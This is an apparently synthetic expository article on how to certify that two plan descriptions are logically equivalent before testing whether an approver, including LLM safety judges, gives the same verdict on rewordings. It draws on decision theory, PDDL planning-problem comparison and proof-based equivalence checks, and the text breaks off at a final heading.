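# Certifying that two natural-language plan descriptions are logically equivalent

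## Why a test of rewordings needs proof that nothing changed

A plan description is a text in ordinary language that sets out which steps someone should take, in what order, under what conditions and for what purpose. A plan usually needs approval before anyone acts on it. The approver may be a supervisor, a committee or a language model that reads the description and returns a verdict. The same plan can be described in many ways, and the verdict should depend on the plan, not the wording. An invariance test checks whether it does. The tester writes a rewording (a second description intended to describe the same plan), shows the approver the two versions separately, and records whether the verdict changes. If it does, the tester attributes the change to the wording.

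The conclusions drawn from a test of rewordings depend on both texts describing the same plan, which the test itself cannot show. Dropping a "then" or adding an "only" can easily change the plan while leaving the text looking much the same, and a tester who misses the change will misread the approver's response. Certifying a pair means showing, in a form that someone else can check, that both texts describe the same plan.

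### Description invariance

The test probes description invariance, the requirement that a choice should not change when the same options are described in other words. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman wrote that "different representations of the same choice problem should yield the same preference." They counted invariance among four substantive assumptions behind expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, and ranked the four by their appeal. Many theorists had given up cancellation, the rule that one may ignore any state of the world in which the options have the same outcome. Some had given up transitivity, the rule that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Dominance, the rule that one should take an option that is better in one state and at least as good in all others, seemed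 essential, and all theorists accepted invariance.

Theories of choice rarely state the principle that what a person chooses depends on the set of available options, however anyone describes that set. The economist Arrow (1981), in *Risk Perception in Psychology and Economics*, borrowed the logicians' word "extensionality" for this principle and called it "so elementary that we hardly notice it". In his example, a shopper's income doubles on the same day as every price. Every number in the description of her budget has changed, but she can afford exactly the same baskets of goods, and economists conclude without further argument that she buys the same one. Tversky and Kahneman explain that theories usually have no axiom for this principle because a model that represents options as random variables already treats two descriptions of the same random variable as one object.

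A tester has only the words to work with, and Blume, Easley and Halpern (2009), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, also start from words. They model an option as a short program, a string of symbols such as "if *t* then *a* else *b*", where *t* is a yes/no question about the world and *a* and *b* are actions or further programs. The decision maker also holds a theory, a set of statements she takes to be true in every state. Two programs are equivalent relative to that theory if they yield the same outcome in every state, under every standard interpretation that makes the theory true. Blume and colleagues can then prove invariance from a form of cancellation, which they assume. It says that if two lists of options contain the same actions in every state the theory allows, and the decision maker weakly prefers each item on the first list to its counterpart on the second, then she is indifferent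 between the items in every pair. When each list has one item, this implies that she is indifferent between equivalent programs. Invariance therefore holds, but only for options that are equivalent relative to a stated theory.

McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, argue that invariance binds a rational person only under two unstated assumptions. One is that the choice of words tells her nothing relevant, which the classic framing experiments often violate. The other is that her preferences are complete, so that she ranks any two options or is exactly indifferent between them. Suppose she considers the first attribute of an option two to three times as important as the second, but has no more exact ratio. An option scoring 5 and 5 beats one scoring 4 and 6, but her values don't rank it against one scoring 4 and 7.5. If she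 picks the 5 and 5 option under one description and the 4 and 7.5 option under an equivalent description, neither pick is an error. A changed verdict therefore doesn't necessarily show that the approver was irrational. It can show that the wording made a difference, but only if the two descriptions are equivalent.

Letting the approver decide whether two descriptions are equivalent works badly for testing the approver, though it works tolerably well for showing people that they are inconsistent by their own standards. Kahneman and Tversky (1984), in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, asked that preferences stay the same across versions that people recognise as equivalent when they see them together. They also recommended framing a decision in more than one way to check how robust a preference is (an early statement of the invariance test). Kahneman later said, in a passage that McKenzie and colleagues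 quote, that the decision maker should determine whether the differences justify different choices. In a test of an approver, this means that one who misreads "only if" as "if" will treat two different plans as the same, and one who calls every pair different can never fail.

### A water main in four descriptions

Take a repair to a water main:

> Notify the 600 households on the line, then shut valve A, then replace the pipe, then test the water. If the test passes, reopen the valve; otherwise keep it shut and deliver water by truck.

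Here are three candidate rewordings.

- The reordered version: "Shut valve A after notifying the 600 households on the line. Then replace the pipe, then test the water. Keep the valve shut and deliver water by truck unless the test passes, in which case reopen the valve."
- The "and" version: "Notify the 600 households on the line and shut valve A, then replace the pipe, then test the water." The rest stays as it was.
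- The "only if" version keeps the first sentence of the original and continues: "Reopen the valve only if the test passes; otherwise keep it shut and deliver water by truck."

The reordered version moves the clauses without changing the plan. The households still hear first, and each test result still leads to the same action.

The "and" version doesn't specify the order of the first two steps. Many readers will assume an order, since English speakers often hear "and" as "and then", but the sentence does not require one. Suppose the crew shuts the valve at 8:00 and the notices go out at 8:30. The crew has followed the "and" version but violated the original. A difference witness is a concrete situation like this one, in which the two descriptions call for different things.

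The "only if" version is harder to catch, because it sounds more careful than the original. Reading "only if" as logicians do, and "otherwise" as "if the test does not pass", the possibilities are these:

| After the test | Original | "Only if" version |
|---|---|---|
| Passes; crew reopens the valve | allowed | allowed |
| Passes; crew leaves the valve shut | forbidden | allowed |
| Does not pass; crew keeps it shut and sends trucks | allowed | allowed |
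| Does not pass; crew reopens the valve | forbidden | forbidden |

The "otherwise" clause had already ruled out reopening the valve without a pass, so the word "only" adds no protection. All it does is remove the duty to restore the supply. The difference witness is the second row, and it is a nasty one: the water is clean, the valve stays shut, and since the duty to send trucks applies only when the test does not pass, 600 households may have neither tap nor truck. (Plenty of people use "only if" to mean "if and only if". On that reading the two texts agree, which is a reason to write down the reading along with the result.)

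Even an innocent rearrangement can depend on an assumption about the world. Suppose the rewording had ended: "If the test fails, keep the valve shut and deliver water by truck; otherwise reopen it." In the notation of Blume and colleagues, with *p* for "the test passes" and *f* for "the test fails", the original ends with "if *p* then reopen else truck" and the new text with "if *f* then truck else reopen". Logic alone allows four combinations of *p* and *f*. The programs agree on the two in which exactly one of them is true. They part when the laboratory returns an inconclusive result, so that neither is true: the original sends trucks, and the new text reopens the valve on water that nobody has cleared. They also part in the odd case where both are true. Add to the theory the statement that every test either passes or fails and never both, and the two troublesome combinations drop out.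 Whether the texts describe the same plan has come to depend on a fact about the laboratory. (The "and" version would slip through this particular formalism, which has conditions but no way to say that one step comes before another.)

### How a bad pair misleads

Suppose an approver passes the original repair plan and refuses the "and" version, which lets the crew cut off 600 households without warning. The refusal is well justified, but a tester who believes the two texts are the same plan will report that wording swayed the approver. The tester could also credit an approver that passes both texts with consistency, when it may have failed to notice that the second text no longer specifies the order of the steps. Both errors start from a false acceptance, in which the checker certifies a pair as equivalent when it is not.

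The opposite error is a false rejection, in which the check fails to certify an equivalent pair, such as the original and the reordered version. One false rejection removes one item from the test. A checker that rejects everything except near-copies does more harm, because the remaining pairs, such as those that only replace "inform" with "notify", are so easy that almost any approver will treat both versions alike.

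*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) suggests how much the kind of rewording could matter. It tested language models that read a record of an AI agent's actions and a written safety policy, then return "safe" or "unsafe". The experiment kept the record fixed and reworded the policy. For DeepSeek-V3.2, swapping in synonyms changed 0.6% of verdicts beyond the model's ordinary noise, while moving the policy's exceptions to the front changed 9.1%. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 1.1% and 6.4%. A checker that approved only synonym swaps would have made both models look nearly stable. The pattern did not hold for Gemini 3 Flash, whose verdicts changed most when the syntax was rearranged, or for the larger GPT-5.6-sol, which showed no excess changes under any of these rewordings.

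A language model can change its verdict even when its input hasn't changed, so a test of rewordings has to account for this ordinary noise. Weng and colleagues ran each identical prompt three times, measured how often the runs disagreed, and subtracted that rate from the rate of changes under rewording. GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts differed in 6.8% of comparisons between runs of the same prompt. Its raw rate of 7 to 9% under rewording would have made it look like the least stable of the four smaller models in the main comparison. After the subtraction, the rate was 1.1%, too small to distinguish from zero. The benchmark *JudgeSense* (2026) also uses each judge's agreement with itself as a baseline, and across twenty-five judges, rewording still lowered agreement on all four of its tasks.

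An approver that never reads the text passes every invariance test, so the tester also needs pairs that should change the verdict. Weng and colleagues switched from a strict policy to a lenient one and saw 32 to 71% of verdicts change, nearly all in the expected direction. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) likewise combines paraphrases, which should not change a score, with inverted answers, which should flip it. The "and" and "only if" versions of the water-main plan could serve as a pair that should change the verdict, provided the tester knows they are not equivalent. If the equivalence check wrongly accepts them, the tester will expect the verdict to stay the same.

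### Evidence and certificates

Most current tests rely on evidence that their rewordings preserve meaning. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini checked that each paraphrase asked for exactly the same information as the original question. Human annotators also judged about 1,250 pairs and reached 92 to 98% agreement, depending on the dataset. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used two judge models, neither of which saw the other's verdict, and dropped a rewrite if either model rejected it on any criterion. Its authors then inspected 50 paraphrases and found no edit that changed the meaning. This is somewhat reassuring, but even if 5% of the rewrites were bad, a random sample of 50 would contain no bad ones about one time in thirteen.

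Evidence of this kind describes a batch of pairs, so it gives reason to trust a typical pair but doesn't show whether a particular pair is an exception. A certificate is a checkable record, for one particular pair, of the kind of equivalence established, the method used, the assumptions made and the error rate. For the reordered water-main text, it might record that the two descriptions allow the same sequences of actions, that "otherwise" covers every result other than a pass, and that a named procedure compared all the cases.

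Weng and colleagues come closer to this than most. Three annotators rated each pair on six points, including the force of the obligation, the set of exceptions and the default rule. A pair counted as certified only if all three annotators found all six points unchanged. On the first attempt, 97% of the rewrites passed. The team regenerated the rest until they passed and released the records for each pair.

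Even so, one of their worked examples looks like a false acceptance. The original clause forbids an agent to share private information without verified authorisation. The rewrite, which they class as certified equivalent, keeps that prohibition and adds that sharing is acceptable once the agent has verified authorisation. This changes "only if" to "if and only if", because authorisation was necessary in the original and is now also sufficient. An agent with verified authorisation whose sharing would help a fraud is a difference witness, because the rewritten clause permits the sharing but the original does not. Other clauses in a full policy might well rule out that sharing, and one example cannot show how many rewrites in the experiment share the flaw. But this rewrite moves an exception, as did those that produced the 9.1%, so some of those changed verdicts may have been reasonable responses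 to a changed rule. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that moving an exception can alter which obligation stands out, and they repeat part of their analysis without such rewrites. Clear-cut cases then account for 15.1 to 34.4% of the remaining verdict changes, compared with 18 to 43% before.

One clause and one awkward case were enough to cast doubt on that pair. Difference witnesses are useful because they can be this short and anyone can check one without trusting the method that found it. No equally short evidence can prove that a pair is equivalent. That requires showing that no witness exists, and what counts as a witness depends on what "the same plan" means.

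## What it means for two plans to be the same

The "and" version of the water-main plan lets the crew shut the valve before it sends out the notices. This makes it a different plan only if the order of the steps matters. Both versions end with the households informed and a new pipe in place, so someone who checks only the result might reasonably call them the same plan. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that computes which actions lead to a goal, use several notions of sameness, which give different answers for pairs like this one. A certificate has to specify which notion it uses, or a reader can't tell which differences it rules out.

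### Five relations, from strict to loose

In the following list, any two plans that satisfy one relation also satisfy all the relations below it.

1. Identical up to renaming: replacing labels consistently turns one written plan into the other.
2. Same steps and order: the plans contain the same steps and put the same pairs of steps in the same order, whichever constraints they spell out.
3. Same executions: in every situation, the plans permit the same courses of action.
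4. Same outcomes: in every situation, the plans can lead to the same final states.
5. Same goal: in every situation, either both plans achieve the stated goal or neither does.

One written version of the start of the repair lists two constraints: notify before shutting the valve, and shut the valve before replacing the pipe. A second version adds that the crew must notify before replacing the pipe. The versions are not identical up to renaming, because one lists two constraints and the other lists three. But they have the same steps and order, because the added constraint follows from the other two. Minton, Bresina and Drummond define equivalence at this level in *Total-Order and Partial-Order Planning*. Two plans are equivalent if their steps can be paired one to one so that paired steps are instances of the same action, and one step precedes another exactly when its partner precedes the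 other's partner. They needed an explicit definition because they gave every step its own label, so no two plans ever had the same set of steps.

Renaming labels preserves a plan's meaning only if the labels mean nothing outside the plan, as with step numbers. If a valve in the street has the letter A painted on it, "valve A" refers to that particular valve. Swapping A and B throughout the text would then keep the plan's form but send the crew to the wrong valve.

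Two plans can differ in their ordering constraints and still permit the same executions. Suppose a plan tells a crew to reopen a valve after a passing result and to send trucks after any other result. A rewording keeps the whole plan and adds, "If the crew both reopens the valve and sends trucks, it reopens the valve first." The new sentence orders two steps that the original leaves unordered, but it never applies because no run contains both steps.

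If an outcome is the set of facts that hold at the end, the original and the "and" version have the same outcomes but not the same executions. (A modeller could make the outcomes differ by adding a fact that records the order, such as "the households heard before they lost their water", which stays true once it is true.) Planning research has good reasons to value the looser relation, having the same outcomes. Bäckström (2011), in *Computational Aspects of Reordering Plans*, uses the example of a small factory that assembles LEGO cars in nine steps, which take 29 time units when done one after another. Dropping the ordering constraints that serve no purpose lets some steps run in parallel and cuts the time to 25. Mounting the top before the wheels cuts it to 16. All three plans put a finished car in storage. Bäckström calls the first change a deordering and the second a reordering. As *Improving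 Plan Execution Flexibility using Block-Substitution* (2024) restates his definitions, a reordering may change the order in any way that keeps the same steps and leaves the plan valid for the task. That freedom is useful to a factory manager, but a tester checking whether a rewording is equivalent can't allow it.

Two plans can have the same goal but different outcomes. An alternative to the original plan is to connect the line to a neighbouring main and abandon the leaking pipe. Both plans give the 600 households safe water, but only the original can end with a new pipe in the ground.

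Some relations in use don't fit on this scale. Top-quality planning means finding every plan up to a given cost. *Some Orders Are Important* (2024) and *Unifying and Certifying Top-Quality Planning* (2024) both define a version in which the user supplies an equivalence relation and the planner may skip any plan equivalent to one it has already found. A common choice is to treat plans as equivalent if they contain the same actions the same number of times, in any order. "Flush the pipe with chlorine, then with clean water" contains the same actions as its reverse, but the reverse leaves chlorine in the pipe. If the goal mentions only a connected pipe, the planner may return either plan and drop the other. The formalism has no check for whether the user's chosen relation suits a given purpose.

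Same executions is the sensible default for a test of rewordings. A looser relation equates plans that an approver may have good reason to treat differently, as with the unannounced shut-off. Anything stricter produces false rejections by separating descriptions that a crew would follow in exactly the same way. The default also matches logical equivalence, under which two descriptions are true in exactly the same situations. A situation here is a complete run of events, covering what the crew did, in what order, and what the laboratory reported, and a description is true in a run if the run complies with it. Logically equivalent descriptions therefore permit the same runs, and a difference witness is a run that complies with only one of the two. The stated purposes of the plans must be compared separately, because two plans can permit the same runs while giving different reasons for them.

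### What both descriptions take for granted

Here are two instructions for the step before the pipe replacement:

> Shut valve A.

> Shut every valve that supplies the line.

If each sentence is read as a requirement that leaves the crew free to do more, whether the two are equivalent depends on the pipe network, which neither describes.

| Assumption about the network | Does shutting every supply valve guarantee that A is shut? | Does shutting A guarantee that every supply valve is shut? |
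|---|---|---|
| None | no | no |
| Valve A supplies the line | yes | no |
| Valve A supplies the line, and no other valve does | yes | yes |

The texts are equivalent only if valve A is the sole supply. If there is a second connection through valve B, the difference witness is a run in which the crew shuts A, leaves B open and cuts into a pipe under pressure. Equivalence therefore depends on a stated theory, as it does in Blume and colleagues' definition of equivalent programs. More careful wording doesn't remove this dependence, because every pair of texts that isn't a trivial rearrangement relies on some fact about the world or about the meanings of words.

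It also matters whether the approver knows the assumption. A tester with a map of the network may certify the two versions as equivalent, while an approver who has never seen the map has good reason to prefer the one that says "every valve". She would then give the two versions different verdicts without making a mistake. So a certificate should rely only on assumptions the approver has been told or can be expected to know, and it is safest to state them in both versions in the same words.

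Whether two descriptions are equivalent can depend on a count, which is easy to overlook. *TIC* (Agarwal and Sreepathy, 2024) discusses two descriptions of a bar, "You have 3 shots; all shots are clean" and a sentence that lists shot 1, shot 2 and shot 3 as clean. They yield the same facts about cleanliness only because the first fixes the number of glasses at three. In a longer example, the text mentions five shot glasses but names only four, and language models that wrote out the facts directly sometimes recorded four clean glasses. Agarwal and Sreepathy instead have the model write the count and a rule that every shot glass is clean, which puts the background knowledge in a form that someone can inspect. A logic program then creates the unnamed fifth glass and derives the individual facts.

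Adding assumptions can make more pairs of plans equivalent, but never fewer, and contradictory assumptions make every pair equivalent. The assumptions therefore need as much scrutiny as the comparison.

### An exact test for the order of steps

Once the steps and the assumptions are settled, the order of the steps can be compared exactly. A partly ordered plan is a set of steps with constraints of the form "x before y", though some pairs of steps may have no constraint. Bäckström treats such a plan as a compact representation of all the orders in which someone could carry out the steps without breaking a constraint. The transitive closure of the constraints is the list produced by adding "x before z" whenever the list contains "x before y" and "y before z", until nothing is left to add.

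Suppose two plans have the same steps, each with its own name, and neither plan's ordering constraints contain a cycle. The plans permit the same sequences exactly when their constraints have the same transitive closure.

Plans with equal closures permit the same sequences, because the closure adds only consequences of the written constraints, and any sequence that respects those constraints also respects the closure. Conversely, plans with different closures permit different sequences. Suppose the closure of plan P contains "x before y" and the closure of plan Q does not. Then Q permits a sequence that starts with all the steps Q requires before y, in any order Q permits, followed by y and then everything else. Since Q does not require x before y, x comes after y in this sequence, which therefore complies with Q and violates P. In practice, this construction turns any mismatch between closures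 into a difference witness.

N stands for notifying the households, S for shutting valve A, R for replacing the pipe and T for testing the water. We can compare the original and the "and" version with a backwards version: "Test the water last. Replace the pipe, but shut valve A first. Notify the 600 households before doing any of this."

| Description | Constraints as written | Transitive closure | Permitted sequences |
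|---|---|---|---|
| Original | N before S, S before R, R before T | all six pairs in the order N, S, R, T | N S R T |
| Backwards version | all six pairs | all six pairs in the order N, S, R, T | N S R T |
| "And" version | N before R, S before R, R before T | five pairs; "N before S" is missing | N S R T and S N R T |

The backwards version passes, although it is worded very differently from the original. The "and" version differs from the original by a single word in its first clause, but it fails because it lacks the pair "N before S". The construction therefore puts S first, with nothing required before it, and then N, R and T. The crew that shuts the valve at 8:00 and sends the notices at 8:30 follows this order.

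Planners would count the missing pair in the plan's favour. *Execution Flexibility in Automated Planning* (2026) measures flexibility with flex, the share of all pairs of steps that a plan does not order, either directly or by transitivity. The original scores 0 out of 6 and the "and" version 1 out of 6, so the "and" version is more flexible, but that flexibility leaves the households worse off.

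The condition that every step has its own name matters when a plan repeats an action. Suppose the crew has to flush the pipe twice and take one sample. Plan P requires flush 1 before the sample and leaves flush 2 free. Plan Q requires flush 1 before both the sample and flush 2. Their closures differ, since P has one constraint and Q has two. But an observer can't tell the two flushes apart, and under both plans sees either "flush, flush, sample" or "flush, sample, flush". The closure test would therefore reject the pair even though the plans are equivalent. A checker can avoid this mistake by comparing the sequences of actions instead of the sequences of labels, though this takes more work.

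A partly ordered plan also has no branches, and it contains only steps that someone must carry out. The end of the water-main plan depends on the test result, so the checker needs one comparison for a passed test and another for every other result. In the "only if" version, the crew may reopen the valve after a passed test but doesn't have to, so no single partly ordered plan describes that case. The checker then has to compare sets of plans. The set for the "only if" version contains a plan that ends with reopening the valve and a plan that stops after the test, while the set for the other version contains only the first.

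### Planning problems in a formal language

Most software for comparing plans works on descriptions in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), the standard formal language for stating planning problems to a computer. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a PDDL specification as two files. The domain file defines the types of object, the predicates (properties and relations such as "is open" or "supplies") and the actions, each with its preconditions and effects. The problem file defines one task by listing its objects, initial facts and goal.

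In the basic fragment of PDDL, known as STRIPS, a state of the world is the set of facts that are true in it. An action *a* is possible in state *s* if *s* contains all its preconditions. Taking the action removes the facts in its delete list and adds those in its add list, so the next state is (*s* − del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*). Shutting valve A, for instance, has the precondition that A is open, deletes that fact and adds the fact that A is shut. A plan is a sequence of possible actions that leads from the initial state to a state containing every goal fact.

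In a problem file, a fact missing from the initial state is false, but a fact missing from the goal can be true or false. A goal therefore usually describes a set of acceptable final states, and two goals that look different can describe the same set.

Neither file contains a plan; a planner computes the plan from both files afterwards. Comparing problem files therefore tests whether two texts describe the same task, which is a looser requirement than prescribing the same steps.

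### Comparing two planning problems

The most careful published comparison of PDDL problem files is in *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez et al., 2024), a benchmark for language models that translate text into PDDL. Earlier evaluations often checked only whether a planner could solve the translated problem. Zuo and colleagues object that a solvable problem may have nothing to do with the text, so they needed to define when a translation is equivalent to a correct reference.

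The definition applies to two problems with the same transition function, the rule that determines how actions change states. The problems are equivalent if some one-to-one mapping between their possible facts also maps the states, initial state, set of goal states and actions of one onto those of the other. Both problem files use the same domain file, so they share the same predicates, and it is enough to look for a one-to-one mapping between the objects.

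The algorithm first builds a scene graph for the initial state and another for the goal, with a node for each object and each listed fact. Edges run from each fact to the objects it is about. Each edge's label records the predicate, the object's position in it (since "b2 on b3" is not "b3 on b2"), and whether the fact belongs to the initial state or the goal.

1. It looks for an early answer. Different numbers of objects, or initial graphs that don't match, mean that the problems are not equivalent. If the full graphs already match as written, the problems are equivalent.
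2. Otherwise it completes each goal by adding every fact that holds in all the goal states reachable from the initial state.
3. It joins the initial graph and the completed goal graph at their shared objects.
4. It tests the two joined graphs for isomorphism: is there a one-to-one matching of nodes that preserves every type, label and connection?

A three-block example, adapted from one in the benchmark, shows the purpose of the completion step. An arm has to reverse the order of two stacked blocks and leave a third block alone.

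| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial facts | arm empty; b1 on the table; b1 clear; b3 on the table; b2 on b3; b2 clear | arm empty; red on the table; red clear; green on the table; blue on green; blue clear |
| Goal facts | b1 on the table; b2 on the table; b3 on b2 | arm empty; red on the table; red clear; blue on the table; green on blue; green clear |

The initial graphs match if b1 corresponds to red, b2 to blue and b3 to green. No other matching works, because each block has a different role at the start: one stands alone, one is on top and one is underneath. Problem 1's goal has three facts and problem 2's has six, so the goal graphs don't match as written and the algorithm moves on to completion. Problem 1's goal settles what every block rests on, so nothing can be on b1 or b3, and both are clear. No block is left for the arm to hold, so the arm is empty. These three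 added facts bring the total to six. Each joined graph now has three object nodes, twelve fact nodes and twelve edges. The matching from the initial state carries "b3 on b2" to "green on blue" and every other goal fact to its counterpart, so the problems are equivalent.

Deleting "b2 on the table" from the goal of problem 1 allows block b2 to end up on b1, in a single tower of three. Two final arrangements then satisfy the goal instead of one, and no renaming can match one arrangement to two, so the problems are no longer equivalent. Every plan for the old goal still achieves the new one, so running the old plan on the new problem would not reveal the difference.

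Sometimes a description leaves open which objects go where, as in "Finish with one tower of two blocks and one single block", which fits many goals. For such tasks, the algorithm has a second mode that treats the objects in the goal as placeholders and tests the initial graphs and the goal graphs separately, without requiring the same matching in both. Take a third problem with the initial facts of problem 1 and the goal "b3 on the table, b1 on b3, b2 on the table". In the ordinary mode it is not equivalent to problem 1, because the initial facts force each block to correspond to itself. In the placeholder mode it is equivalent, because both goals describe a tower of two and a single block. That verdict is right if the description only asks for one tower of two and one single block, but wrong if it asks for the stack to be turned upside down. The benchmark sets the mode by type of task, but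 someone certifying a rewording would have to work out from the text whether the identity of the objects matters.

Even the ordinary mode allows more renaming than a tester should want. Suppose two problem files each list two open valves, A and B, and no other facts. The goal is to shut A in one file and B in the other. Swapping the names turns one problem into the other, so they are equivalent by the definition. If A serves a row of houses and B a hospital, and the encoding leaves that out, the check would certify two plainly different plans as equivalent. A simple fix is to require objects with real-world names to correspond to themselves, and to allow renaming only for labels that the descriptions introduce.

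A larger obstacle to comparing plans is that this method doesn't compare their steps. If the goal is a replaced pipe and doesn't include notification, the original repair plan and one that omits the notices correspond to the same problem. The method also covers only the STRIPS fragment, which has no durations, quantities or uncertain results. That excludes the laboratory test in the water-main plan, whose result decides what the crew does next.

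Goal completion is the other limit. Zuo and colleagues wrote its rules by hand for only three domains: Blocks World, Gripper (a robot carries balls between rooms) and a simplified Floor Tile (robots paint a grid). In Gripper, for example, if the goal puts every ball in a room, every gripper that the goal doesn't mention must be free. They simplified Floor Tile so that painted tiles and other robots no longer block a robot's way, which left fewer implied facts to work out. Their theorem that the algorithm agrees with the definition depends on these rules finding every implied fact, and for Gripper they support this with a short argument that they could find no further rules. That is probably enough for Gripper, which has three actions, but it would be weak support in a domain with hundreds.

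In principle, a planner could complete goals in any domain. To test whether a fact follows from the goal, it would search for a plan that achieves the goal while the fact is false. If no such plan exists, the fact belongs in the completed goal. But each candidate fact needs its own search, and proving that no plan exists can take a great deal of computation.

The gap remained in September 2026. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) could use the semantic check only for the same three domains. For three other classical domains and six sets of problems with times or quantities, it used structural matching, which looks for a renaming that makes the listed objects, initial facts, goal facts and optimisation target identical. Structural matching doesn't complete the goal, so it would reject problems 1 and 2 above as a match because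 one lists three goal facts and the other lists six. *PDDLCoder* (2026), which covers 711 problems in 23 domains, runs the plans from its generated files in a simulator. It doesn't claim that the files are equivalent to the references, because one description allows several valid encodings.

### Comparing domains and optimisation problems

A rewording can also change the rules under which a plan operates. "Never shut a valve before notifying the households it serves" applies to all repairs, and it naturally belongs in the domain file as a precondition of shutting a valve. *D-VAL* (Shrinah, Long and Eder, 2021) describes a tool that compares two domain models for "functional equivalence".

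Their definition of functional equivalence uses reach sets. For a given collection of objects, the reach set of a domain is the set of all pairs of states (*s*, *s′*) such that some sequence of the domain's actions leads from *s* to *s′*. Two domains are functionally equivalent if some one-to-one mapping between their predicates, matching only predicates with the same number of arguments, makes their reach sets equal for every collection of objects. Such domains can solve the same problems, though perhaps by different steps.

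This is close to the relation of same outcomes, and Shrinah and colleagues chose it deliberately. An earlier paper, Shoeeb and McCluskey's *On Comparing Planning Domain Models* (2011), had introduced strong and weak equivalence. Shrinah and colleagues summarise strong equivalence as a one-to-one renaming of everything in the domain, and weak equivalence as requiring the domains to represent the same problems and have the same valid plans, again up to renaming. They argue that the two notions coincide, because if every problem has the same plans in both domains, the graphs of reachable states must have the same shape, and the domains can differ only in their names. They therefore loosened the requirement to let the plans differ.

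The water company's rules show which differences this looser definition still detects. Suppose a domain gains a combined action, "isolate the line", which has the same effect as notifying the households and then shutting the valve. The reach set stays the same because the action only shortens an existing route, so the two domains are functionally equivalent. Removing the precondition that households must be notified before the valve is shut does change the reach set. The new domain can go from "open, not notified" to "shut, not notified", which the old one cannot do because every route to a shut valve includes the notification and no action undoes it. A definition that ignores the steps therefore still catches the missing warning, but only if the warning was written into the rules. If it were just an instruction for one particular repair, "notify, then shut", it would not appear in the domain.

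To test functional equivalence, the tool first uses a planner to find and remove redundant actions such as "isolate the line". A constraint solver then looks for a single mapping of predicates that makes the remaining actions of one domain match those of the other. Each of the 75 comparisons, built from 13 competition domains, took less than 43 seconds. The method always gives the right answer for domains in which no two actions have similar effects. When two actions do have similar effects, as when a lift can reach a floor by going up or down, the method can sometimes prove equivalence but can never disprove it. Four of the 13 domains had such actions. Both models must also have the same number of predicates, so the method cannot handle a rewording that splits one notion into two.

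When the steps matter, the comparison must be stricter. *Theory Alignment via a Classical Encoding of Regular Bisimulation* compares two PDDL models by a bisimulation, a correspondence between their states under which each action leads from matching states to matching states. Because this tracks which action produced each change, it comes closer to the relation of same executions. *Comparing Planning Domain Models Using Answer Set Programming* starts from strong equivalence and measures how similar two domains are. This may help an engineer find differences, but it doesn't certify that there are none.

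Some plans are optimisation problems, in which someone chooses quantities to minimise a cost within limits. *EquivaMap* (Zhai, Lawless and colleagues, 2025) compares such formulations by looking for a mapping between their solutions. It defines formulation α′ as equivalent to formulation α if an efficient procedure can produce an efficiently computable function that turns any optimal solution of α′ into an optimal solution of α. This relation can hold from α′ to α but fail in the other direction, so it isn't strictly an equivalence, and a tester who wants one would have to run the check both ways.

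A language model proposes the mapping. The program then solves α′ with a standard solver, applies the mapping to the solution, and checks that the result satisfies all the constraints in α and is optimal for α. It accepts the pair if any of three attempts succeeds. This approach is attractive because a bad mapping usually fails the check, which doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

Simpler methods did much worse than the mapping method on Zhai and colleagues' test set. Comparing optimal objective values rejects equivalent formulations when one counts hours and the other minutes, and it accepts two unrelated problems if their objective is always zero. A graph-matching test recognised none of the equivalent pairs, since adding a redundant constraint or an auxiliary variable changes the graph. A language model asked to judge equivalence directly recognised 3.3% of the pairs that differed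 by redundant constraints. The mapping method classified every pair in the reported results correctly.

That perfect score needs careful interpretation, because the method checks the mapping on only one set of numbers. Suppose the water company wants to deliver 12,000 litres with as few trucks as possible, each truck carries 3,000 litres, and there are six drivers. The answer is four trucks. A rewording that drops the driver limit also gives four trucks, so the identity mapping passes and the method accepts the pair, which is correct under its own definition. But if demand doubles to 24,000 litres, the original formulation has no solution, while the rewording gives eight trucks for six drivers. Some non-equivalent pairs in the test set remove a constraint, but always one that was binding at the optimum, so the results don't cover this case.

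## Why a proof of logical equivalence can accept too much

A proof covers every case, unlike a check that tries a single set of numbers. In a proof assistant such as Lean, mathematicians write statements and proofs in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel verifies every step. But even a flawless proof can show that two unrelated statements are equivalent.

Researchers ran into this problem while grading autoformalisation, the automatic translation of mathematical statements from ordinary language into a formal one. The grader compares a model's translation, the candidate, with a trusted reference translation. Comparing them symbol by symbol doesn't work, because two correct translations can express the same property differently, such as "n is even" and "n leaves no remainder when divided by two". The natural alternative is bidirectional entailment, which means proving the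 candidate from the reference and the reference from the candidate.

### Any two theorems imply each other

A prover can use Mathlib, Lean's main library, to prove that 5 is prime and that √2 is irrational. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi et al., 2026) uses this pair to show how statements with different meanings can be proved logically equivalent. To prove that the first implies the second, a prover can assume that 5 is prime, ignore that assumption and prove from the library that √2 is irrational. It can prove the converse the same way. The proof has the form P ↔ True ↔ Q, and it works for any P and Q provable from the library.

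The verdict is technically correct. Logical equivalence is relative to stated assumptions, and here the assumptions are the whole library. The library alone implies both statements, so both are true in every situation it allows and no difference witness exists.

A stronger prover makes this problem worse. A prover too weak to show that √2 is irrational would correctly reject the pair, but only because it couldn't find a proof, while a strong one finds both proofs and accepts the pair. *AIProver* (2026) describes the same flaw for special cases. Suppose the reference states that *a* + *b* = *b* + *a* for all whole numbers, and the candidate states only that 2 + 3 = 3 + 2. The candidate follows from the reference, and standard automation proves the reference without using the candidate. The check therefore succeeds in both directions, even though the candidate omits almost all of the theorem.

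A very strict test doesn't help much. In Lean, two expressions are definitionally equal if unfolding definitions and computing turns one into the other. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking and Improving Autoformalization* that, for a natural number *n*, *n* + 0 is definitionally equal to *n* but 0 + *n* is not. On 200 pairs labelled by experts, definitional equality accepted only 8 of the 70 equivalent ones. *Beyond Theorem Proving* (2025) similarly concludes that definitional equality is too strict for comparing a model's answer with the correct one, and that provable equality is too weak.

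### Restricting the search for a proof

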